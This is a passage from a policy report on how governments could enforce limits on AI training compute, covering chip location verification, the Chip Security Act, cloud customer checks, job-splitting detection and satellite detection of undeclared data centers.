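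Manufacturers do some checking too, but a customer can refuse to cooperate. Huang told the senators that Nvidia tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company in the first section's smuggling case, and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

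US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments that already looked suspicious, a practice that Reuters uncovered and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses. These devices can reveal a smuggling route, but they are not a practical way to follow millions of chips for years.

### How a location check works

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip physically is. The method that has attracted the most interest, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, uses the travel time of a signal.

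The chip needs a secret cryptographic key, stored in a protected part of its circuitry. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signed number, and the server records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. The signature shows which chip replied, since only that chip should hold the key.

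The server then turns the time into a distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre.

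Whether that is precise enough depends on how far the chip's permitted location is from the places where it is prohibited. Suppose a chip is permitted in Singapore and answers a server there in 10 milliseconds. It can't be on China's Hainan island, which is more than 1,900 km away, or in Shenzhen, from which a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The check can't distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia, but that may not matter to an export control officer.

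The same 10-millisecond reply would prove very little if the server were in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, because the chip could be in Guangzhou, about 800 km away. To rule out China, the server would need a reply within a millisecond or two, or measurements from several other servers whose circles overlap only on the Vietnamese side of the border.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than a timing check, but it is easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper also recommends combining timing checks with a central chip registry. A location is of limited use if officials don't know where the chip should be.

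### What a missing reply means

A timing check works only on a chip that is switched on and connected, so it can't find one in a warehouse, a shipping container or an unplugged server. These situations are ordinary, since according to Huang, servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data center.

A missing reply is therefore ambiguous. The chip may be in China, but it may also have failed, be behind a firewall that blocks the server, or belong to a laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet for security. If a server checks 100,000 chips and 1 percent are unreachable for innocent reasons on any given day, officials will see 1,000 missing replies that day in addition to any from smuggled chips.

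Regulators could narrow down which unresponsive chips to investigate by looking at patterns. A chip that stops replying for a weekend is probably under repair. If 2,000 chips from one order have never replied six months after delivery, someone should go and look. A smuggler who knows this has to explain the missing replies or supply false ones, both of which cost money. But the six-month wait that protects honest owners also gives a dishonest one twice as much time as the example training run takes.

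If someone extracts a chip's key, a computer at the approved site could use it to sign replies for a chip that is elsewhere, and the reply times would match the approved site. To prevent this, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be identified by the physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

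Even an accurate reply doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in another country can rent chips in Singapore, and those chips will still pass the location check.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough recent assessment. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only two methods meet all four criteria.

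| Method | How it places a chip | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site and looks | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware in for checking | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector looks through a camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the installed hardware | No |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver uses satellite signals | No |
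| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest a place | No |
| Ping-based verification | A server times the chip's signed reply | Yes |

All of the rejected methods fall short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability as well.

To compare the two that passed, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would catch. Physical inspections didn't catch more chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. However, the scenarios all come from one model, so an error in how it represents smugglers would affect all of them. CSET still recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

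R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary on CSET's report, gives CSET's range for a worldwide system as 39 to 500 trusted servers. Some chips under export control lack the protected circuitry for storing a key. The signing could take place in ordinary software, which is cheapest but least secure, or in new hardware, which is most secure but can't help with chips already sold. As a middle course, CSET favours updating the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device.

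CSET expects these checks to produce leads for investigators and to make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He also says that ping-based checks, the best option he reviewed, have "serious limitations."

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip exported to a foreign country, re-exported, or transferred within one.

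The Act defines a mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic on-site audits and ping-based checks, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the Act could lead to a network of timing servers or to little more than signed company statements.

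The Chip Security Act's deadlines are long, and most are longer than in the May 2025 version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. It is a lay critic's reading, but it quotes the bill at length.

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
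| Duty to report failed checks and tampering is in place | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, so Commerce could move faster.

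The committee version of the bill makes the reporting duty stricter in one respect. The bill as introduced would have required exporters to tell BIS when they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The committee version would require them to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for verification or repairs. Exporters would therefore have to report a chip that had not responded for a long time, which partly solves the problem of missing replies.

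Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so an owner could hide violations before the inspectors arrive. This is a good objection, and Commerce could address it by regulation without waiting for Congress to amend the bill.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's version of the defence bill already includes it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the final text. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The White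 House had not endorsed them, and lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the start of the month. As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, and its final terms could differ from those of March. If Congress leaves it out of the defence bill and doesn't pass it separately before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the technology is ready, and whether it is safe

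The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account is weak evidence on its own.

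In independent work, IAPS found that software-only timing checks looked feasible and fairly cheap, and CSET reached a broadly favourable view of feasibility two years later. It is fairer to criticise such systems as untested, since no one has publicly shown one working worldwide against owners who are trying to defeat it.

The security objection is that attackers could exploit any new way to reach a chip. R Street's commentary identifies two weak points. The first is the protected area that holds the chip's key, which engineers designed to keep outsiders out but which would now have to connect to a network. The second is the timing servers, which an attacker could flood with traffic or mislead by delaying messages. Such an attack could make thousands of honest owners look like smugglers for a day.

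The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism, and the chip was never widely adopted. The Center was writing about the bill as introduced, and its most serious warnings are about a remote "kill switch", which that version required officials only to study. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

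Supporters reply that a location check doesn't require such a switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without revealing what it computes, and that chip operators already collect more intrusive data, such as each chip's power use and temperature. These points address the privacy concern better than the security concern. The check would probably add little security risk at a commercial data center whose servers already report to outside systems, but more at a site that keeps its machines isolated. The bill also allows physical inspections, which would suit isolated sites better.

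### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

Nvidia has begun to track some chips without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first interview with House committees, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. This Nvidia tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* adds that Nvidia will continue its on-site inspections after delivery.

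Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance. It estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is evidence that chip tracking is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would work against a hostile owner, because until now its users have mostly had no reason to cheat it.

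Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, enough for about three example runs but a small part of the millions of data-center chips that Nvidia has sold. The new requirement leaves out cloud companies based in the United States and, as announced, foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. The requirement is also Nvidia's policy rather than law, so Nvidia can change it. BIS would get the information through audits and would not have its own registry.

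### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how badly the older methods have worked. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and the chips smuggled in those schemes set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

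The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If the known cases added up to 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling were hidden and a million if 90 percent were. Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

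That article also summarises an investigation by C4ADS, an American nonprofit, which found three main routes. Chinese universities and research institutes buy restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts, other chips pass through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and shell companies hide the real buyer. C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million through the research institutions in about half a year, and $13.4 million of chips through third countries between 2022 and 2025. At the same price, roughly $30,000 each, 450,000 chips would cost more than $13 billion. Shell companies, the largest of the three categories, may account for much of the difference between that total and the amounts traced through the other two routes.

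The biggest known case is larger than either of those sums. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server maker over about $2.5 billion of servers. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user, while the group had servers repacked in unmarked boxes for China and set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* uses that figure to argue for the Chip Security Act. At $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server, so even half that sum might buy enough for the example run.

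The alleged scheme relied on paperwork that named an acceptable user and on dummy servers that inspectors could count in place of the real ones. Inspectors would have had a much better chance of noticing if they had asked each machine to sign a random number with its chip's key, because a dummy server could not have signed with the key of a chip that was already in China.

### Chips at home and chips made in China

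These measures mainly cover chips that cross a border, so they are poorly suited to enforcing a limit on training. The Chip Security Act applies to chips in foreign countries, Nvidia's requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, and BIS licences mostly apply to exports. An American company that buys 32,000 chips from an American supplier and installs them in Texas does not have to report their location under any of these measures.

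Of the three violators in the first section, registries and location checks are suited to catching only the firm with a hidden cluster abroad. The laboratory that overruns its limit keeps its chips where it said it would, and the unlicensed tenant uses someone else's chips, which are also in the right place. A hidden cluster inside the United States would go undetected unless a seller or an employee reported it.

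A domestic registry could use much of the same technology because the chips are the same, but it would need a new legal duty. Makers and server companies could report each delivery within the country, and owners could register the chips they already hold. The American reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have collected a little of this information, but only for the very largest clusters. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would go further, requiring a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect.

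Chips made in China are harder to track. Huawei leads the country's effort to replace Nvidia, and neither BIS nor Nvidia can send a timing signal to a Huawei chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain about 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The November rule addresses that route by requiring factories to get a licence before they transfer certain advanced chips whose designers BIS has not approved or authorized. A chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese buyer never goes through that licensing step, and only the Chinese government is in a position to register it.

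## Knowing who rents computing power: customer checks by cloud providers

A location check doesn't show who is renting a chip, but the cloud provider knows who pays. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to verify that customer and report specified activity. As of early December 2026, no US rule requires this for large training runs in general. BIS proposed a rule in January 2024 that covered only foreign customers, but appears never to have finalized it. A narrower rule, in effect since November 2026, is aimed at companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

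### What a provider can see and do

Suppose the unlicensed tenant from the first section wants to rent 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider would identify the customer and its real owners, then estimate how much computation the job would take. If the estimate passed the threshold, the provider would report the customer, and it would refuse or suspend service if the customer had no licence or wouldn't identify its owners.

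Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in a public comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that providers already hold most of the data needed to estimate a customer's computation, because they record usage for billing. A provider can calculate an upper limit from the type of chip and the number of chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data.

The example run takes about 69 million H100-hours if the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed. A provider can't be sure how efficiently a customer uses the chips, so a cautious one would assume full speed:

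10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

The tenant's 32,000 chips would reach that figure on about day 36. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilization would not report the run until day 90, when it finished. A company using the same chips to answer customers' questions would trigger the same report, because a bill doesn't show whether chips were used for training or inference.

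A provider could report much earlier if it relied on the customer's reservation instead of the running total of computing power used, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips normally has to say in advance how many it needs and for how long.

Heim and Egan argue that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips, because a provider can cut off access at any point, while an exporter has little control over a chip once it has shipped. They recommended checking customers only above 10^26 operations and restricting named companies of concern instead of whole countries. They warned that a blanket ban would send customers to less regulated providers and push China to build its own capacity. US policy has since moved towards the broader restrictions they advised against.

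### The US proposal of January 2024

BIS published its proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required every US cloud provider to have a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it.

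The provider would verify those identities, through documents or other means, and log the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Its procedures would also have to say when it would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it couldn't identify.

Under a separate duty, a provider would have 15 days to report any transaction that it knew could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and how the customer would protect the model's weights.

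The 15 days could start before training did, because the rule's definition of a transaction included proposed deals, and one of its examples was a signed agreement to train a model. In another example, a provider learned only after training had begun that the model would meet the technical conditions, and it would have to report then. This second example is the relevant one for a tenant that rents capacity for a permitted run and lets the run expand.

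The proposal left the technical conditions, including any FLOP threshold, to later rules. The executive order that led to it had set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US provider and rent it to others, would have had to run the same identity checks. They would have sent their training reports to the provider, which would have had to pass them to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. A provider that knew a reseller hadn't fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), BIS expected the rule to affect about 25 core providers directly, but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 resellers. Many of those resellers are probably small firms with no staff assigned to trace a customer's owners.

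The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" banning or restricting accounts held by a particular foreign person or by people in a particular foreign jurisdiction. These would have been a poor way to stop a training run. They could be imposed only for malicious cyber activity, not merely for exceeding a compute limit, and providers would have had 180 days to act after the decision, enough time to complete the example run twice.

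### What remains of its legal basis

According to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the proposal's identity checks are based on Executive Order 13984 and its training reports on Executive Order 14110. President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021. In January 2025 he revoked the second, which President Biden had issued.

That revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports. The identity checks rest on the separate 2021 order, so they still seem to have a legal basis. BIS could in principle finalize the checks alone, and would then have records of who the foreign customers are but no reports on what they train. AGORA still listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025, and BIS doesn't appear to have completed either part since.

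The proposed rule's largest gap was that it exempted an account once the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. An American start-up could have rented 32,000 chips in breach of a US compute limit without any provider having to report it. The gap exists partly because both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with threats from abroad. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover domestic customers.

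### The cluster clause in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster, whether their customers were American or foreign. The duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which broadly meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

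The operator would have had to identify that customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly. The clause therefore included most elements of a cloud customer check, but not automatic reporting. The operator would have kept records and given them to the state's attorney general on request, so the attorney general would first have needed a reason to ask.

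The bill set the minimum size of a computing cluster at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, the same threshold that BIS proposed for its cluster reports that September. A provider with only the example run's 32,000 chips would therefore not have had to check any customers. A definition based on each customer's total use rather than cluster size would have closed that gap. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no equivalent requirement for customer checks.

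### Renting from abroad

The US government has paid more attention to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the practice to a BIS rule of October 2023, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule didn't specify whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared free to rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of the chips.

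BIS now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity.

Two licence requirements in the November 2026 rule address the practice. One covers shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The other covers supplies to data centers that give Chinese and certain other companies the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th. A Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates the shipment restrictions to the 17th.

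BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* (2026), data centers that US companies operate there are exempt. To use the exemption, suppliers must file monthly reports that list the parties, the destination, and the product, quantity and processing performance of the chips. These reports would give BIS part of the chip registry it lacks, but only for a few countries.

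The data center licence makes customer checks part of selling chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether companies from the restricted countries indirectly own or control its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. It can also apply to chips that are already installed, because an operator needs permission if it later starts renting them to a restricted company.

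This reaches foreign cloud companies that no American KYC law could easily cover, since they need American chips. But the rule has three gaps that matter for a training run:

- Data centers that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which takes them to 17 February 2027. A customer who began the example run on the day the rule took effect could finish it by then.
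- The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the company files a notice with BIS. Someone would have to check the workload to know that the chips did nothing else.
- The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It therefore probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia which never left the United States, a case the 2024 proposal would have covered.

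The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had sought this authority by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it require licences for remote access and penalize violations. WilmerHale note that the outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of the bureau's powers, so an operator could argue that BIS has now taken a power it previously asked Congress for. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate hasn't passed its version, which faces the same 3 January deadline as the Chip Security Act.

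The AI Overwatch Act would go further. The bill began mainly as a way to give Congress more say over chip exports, and Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the revised wording lawmakers circulated in November would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as China's remote access to them, including through overseas data centers. BIS can grant a licence under its own rule, but a statutory ban would remove that option.

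| Measure | Customers covered | What triggers it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of January 2024 | Foreign persons | Opening an account, with a further report for training a large model | Not finalized |
| SB 1047 cluster clause | All customers | Using enough computing power to train a covered model | Vetoed |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Access to more than about 750 H100s | In force |
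| Remote Access Security Act | For BIS to decide | For BIS to decide | Passed by the House only |
| Revised AI Overwatch Act | China | Remote access to the most advanced chips | Under discussion for the defence bill |

The measures in force or before Congress depend mainly on the customer's country. A French or American company could rent enough chips for an unauthorized run without triggering the data center license requirement.

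### Splitting a job to stay below the threshold

Any reporting threshold gives a tenant a reason to split up its job to stay below it, a practice called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether providers could detect this. A tenant might run the pieces one after another, passing partly trained weights from each to the next, or run them at the same time and exchange updates between them. It might also disguise training as another kind of work, such as a weather simulation.

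The proposed method makes five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
5. A developer won't wait more than about 18 months for its model.

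Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the fourth is only partly in place. The first is doubtful when a job is split into pieces, because many more than ten companies can host a single piece.

The method first checks each job against limits on its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its servers. A job that exceeds any of these limits counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that a piece one-hundredth the size of the forbidden run still counts.

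A second calculation adds up one customer's suspect jobs that ran in sequence, and those that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

That speed limit would catch many innocent customers. Completing 10^26 operations in three to four years takes only about 800 to 1,100 H100s at full speed, close to the 750 in the BIS rule. Renting 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $17.5 million a year, which a company that runs a popular chatbot and trains nothing could easily afford. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. They also assume that few companies are large enough to need inspecting, which is more convincing at 32,000 chips than at 1,000.

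The paper reports no experiments. It argues that a customer disguising a training run can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs, and that splitting the job into successive pieces doesn't change the total. Both points are sound, but they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a real cloud. Researchers could test it on public records of cloud workloads, but those records don't represent frontier training.

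The method is least certain when a job is spread over several providers. Each provider holds only part of the record. The calculation starts from a customer's identity, so two subsidiaries with different names count as two customers unless someone has traced them to the same owner. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names on both lists. The comparison would be far more useful if the lists included verified owners as well as account names.

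Heim and Egan also want the Commerce Department to collect regional totals of rented computing power every six months, to spot a suspicious rise in smaller jobs. The totals might reveal a trend, but the example run could begin and end between two collections.

Parallel pieces of a training run need to communicate, which gives providers another clue. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this communication about 500-fold, though with only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion weights. They still expect the traffic from a frontier run to be conspicuous.

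A rough calculation makes that less certain. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending a full update 100,000 times would move 200,000 terabytes. A 500-fold reduction leaves 400 terabytes, which averages about 0.4 gigabits per second over 90 days. A busy video service could easily send that much. The regular timing of the updates would probably be a better clue than their volume, and so would their leaving the data center at all, since an ordinary training job has little reason to send data outside. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the pieces could train with almost no communication, and say regulators might then need checks built into the hardware.

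### What bank reporting suggests

The idea of structuring comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and file a separate report when they suspect a crime. In fiscal year 2023, the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed large banks in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. This figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because banks want lighter reporting duties and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank that filed them. It still suggests that a regulator can collect far more reports than it can act on.

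Reports on training runs would be much rarer than bank reports, at least with a high threshold. A tenant would have to spend about $140 million to rent the chips for the example run, and few customers spend that much, so officials could read every report. Lowering the threshold to catch the pieces of a divided run would require reports on many more customers. Delay would also do more harm than in banking, because investigators can often recover money later, but a model will already be finished if an official reads the report four months late.

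Banking law makes it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid reporting, even if the money came from a legal source, and a compute rule could copy this directly. With a similar offence for computing power, a prosecutor would have to prove that a tenant divided its job to avoid reporting, but wouldn't have to reconstruct the whole training run. The 2024 proposal's definition of a transaction covered arrangements designed to evade the special measures, but it didn't mention evasion of the training reports.

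### Whom cloud checks would miss

Shell companies complicate any identity check. Under the 2024 proposal, someone who owned less than 25 percent of a customer counted as an owner only if they exercised substantial control, so when shareholdings were scattered, the provider would have had to judge who controlled the company. Payment records would help, because they could show who is funding a new company that has no products but a $140 million cloud bill. The proposal would have required providers to record the source of payment for foreign customers.

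Foreign providers are harder to reach. The 2024 proposal covered US companies and their foreign branches, and Morrison Foerster thought BIS might later exclude foreign subsidiaries. The proposal would have placed no duty on a Malaysian company renting its own chips to a European customer. The host government could impose one. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would show how much computing power a data center has, but not who rents it.

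Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest cloud providers, and they also develop AI models. When one of them trains a model on its own chips, there is no separate provider to check the customer, so an enforcer would have to rely on declarations and inspections. A provider that has invested in a customer also has a financial reason not to cut it off. The 2024 proposal addressed part of this problem, since one of its examples required a report when a US company invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits.

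A firm that owns its cluster has no cloud provider, but it may rent the building, and the landlord will know roughly how much electricity it uses. However, in the 2024 proposal's example of a developer that kept its machines in another company's facility, the developer had to report, but the landlord did not.

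## Finding undeclared data centers

An undeclared cluster still needs a building, electricity, cooling and staff, so an enforcer can look for signs of it in satellite images, utility records, building permits, suppliers' sales and reports from employees. A government with good records would probably find a site as large as the example run's, which draws about 45 megawatts. It could easily overlook a site a tenth as large among ordinary commercial buildings, so it would depend more on purchase records and informants to find one. Even after finding a site of either size, the government wouldn't know what the chips inside are computing.

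### How large the site would be

| | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips | about 32,000 | about 3,200 |
| Servers with eight chips each | 4,000 | 400 |
| Floor space for the racks | about 3,000 square metres | about 300 square metres |
| Power | 45 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Electricity over the whole run | 97,000 MWh | 9,700 MWh |
| Cost of the chips at $30,000 each | $960 million | $96 million |

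The floor space allows three square metres for each rack of four servers, and leaves out cooling and electrical equipment.

The larger cluster's 45 megawatts is about the average demand of 37,000 American homes. That is normal for a large commercial data center, and a steelworks with an electric furnace can draw twice as much. The smaller cluster's 4.5 megawatts is closer to the demand of a big hospital complex, and its racks would fit in a space not much larger than a tennis court.

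### Satellite and thermal images

Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a metre across. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Substations and rows of backup generators are other signs. Construction usually takes months, so analysts have several chances to notice it before training starts.

An analyst has less to see when a company converts an existing building. xAI put its first Memphis cluster in a former appliance factory and had it running in 122 days. The walls and roof were already there, so an analyst would have had to notice the new equipment around the building.

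Thermal images can help because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Each thermal pixel in the free images from the American Landsat satellites covers an area about 100 metres across, which receives roughly 10 megawatts of midday sunlight. A 45-megawatt site gives off more than four times that much heat, but a 4.5-megawatt site gives off less than half. Night images avoid the sunlight, but cooling systems still send much of the heat away in moving air or water vapour, which a camera that measures surface temperature largely misses.

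Wasil and colleagues consider thermal imaging particularly promising, but acknowledge that building underground or cooling with a large body of water could weaken the signal. Electricity records and water-use permits would partly compensate, since an underground cluster needs as much power as one on the surface.

Outsiders have already used thermal images to check on an AI company. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had xAI's Memphis site photographed from the air. The images showed 35 gas turbines, at least 33 of them hot, but the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The site was already well known, so the group did not have to find it.

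The same is true of most public mapping of AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest ones from satellite images, permits and company statements. Rahman (2026) cites this work in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to argue that a developer can't hide a frontier-scale data center, because it takes up too much space and power. That argument is convincing for sites of several hundred megawatts, but less certain for a site of 45 megawatts.

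An estimate based only on visible cooling equipment may be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction. An analyst might estimate a 45-megawatt site at anywhere from 22 to 90 megawatts, which is half to twice the power the example run needs. A permit that states the site's electrical capacity would narrow that range.

These are errors in measuring a known site. No public test appears to show how often analysts would find a small or disguised data center. A government could run such a test fairly cheaply by giving analysts images of a region where it knows every data center and asking them to find the sites without giving them the addresses. Until someone does, it makes sense to use images much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to check what governments have declared and plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a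 working paper from the research organisation RAND, likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Electricity records and building permits

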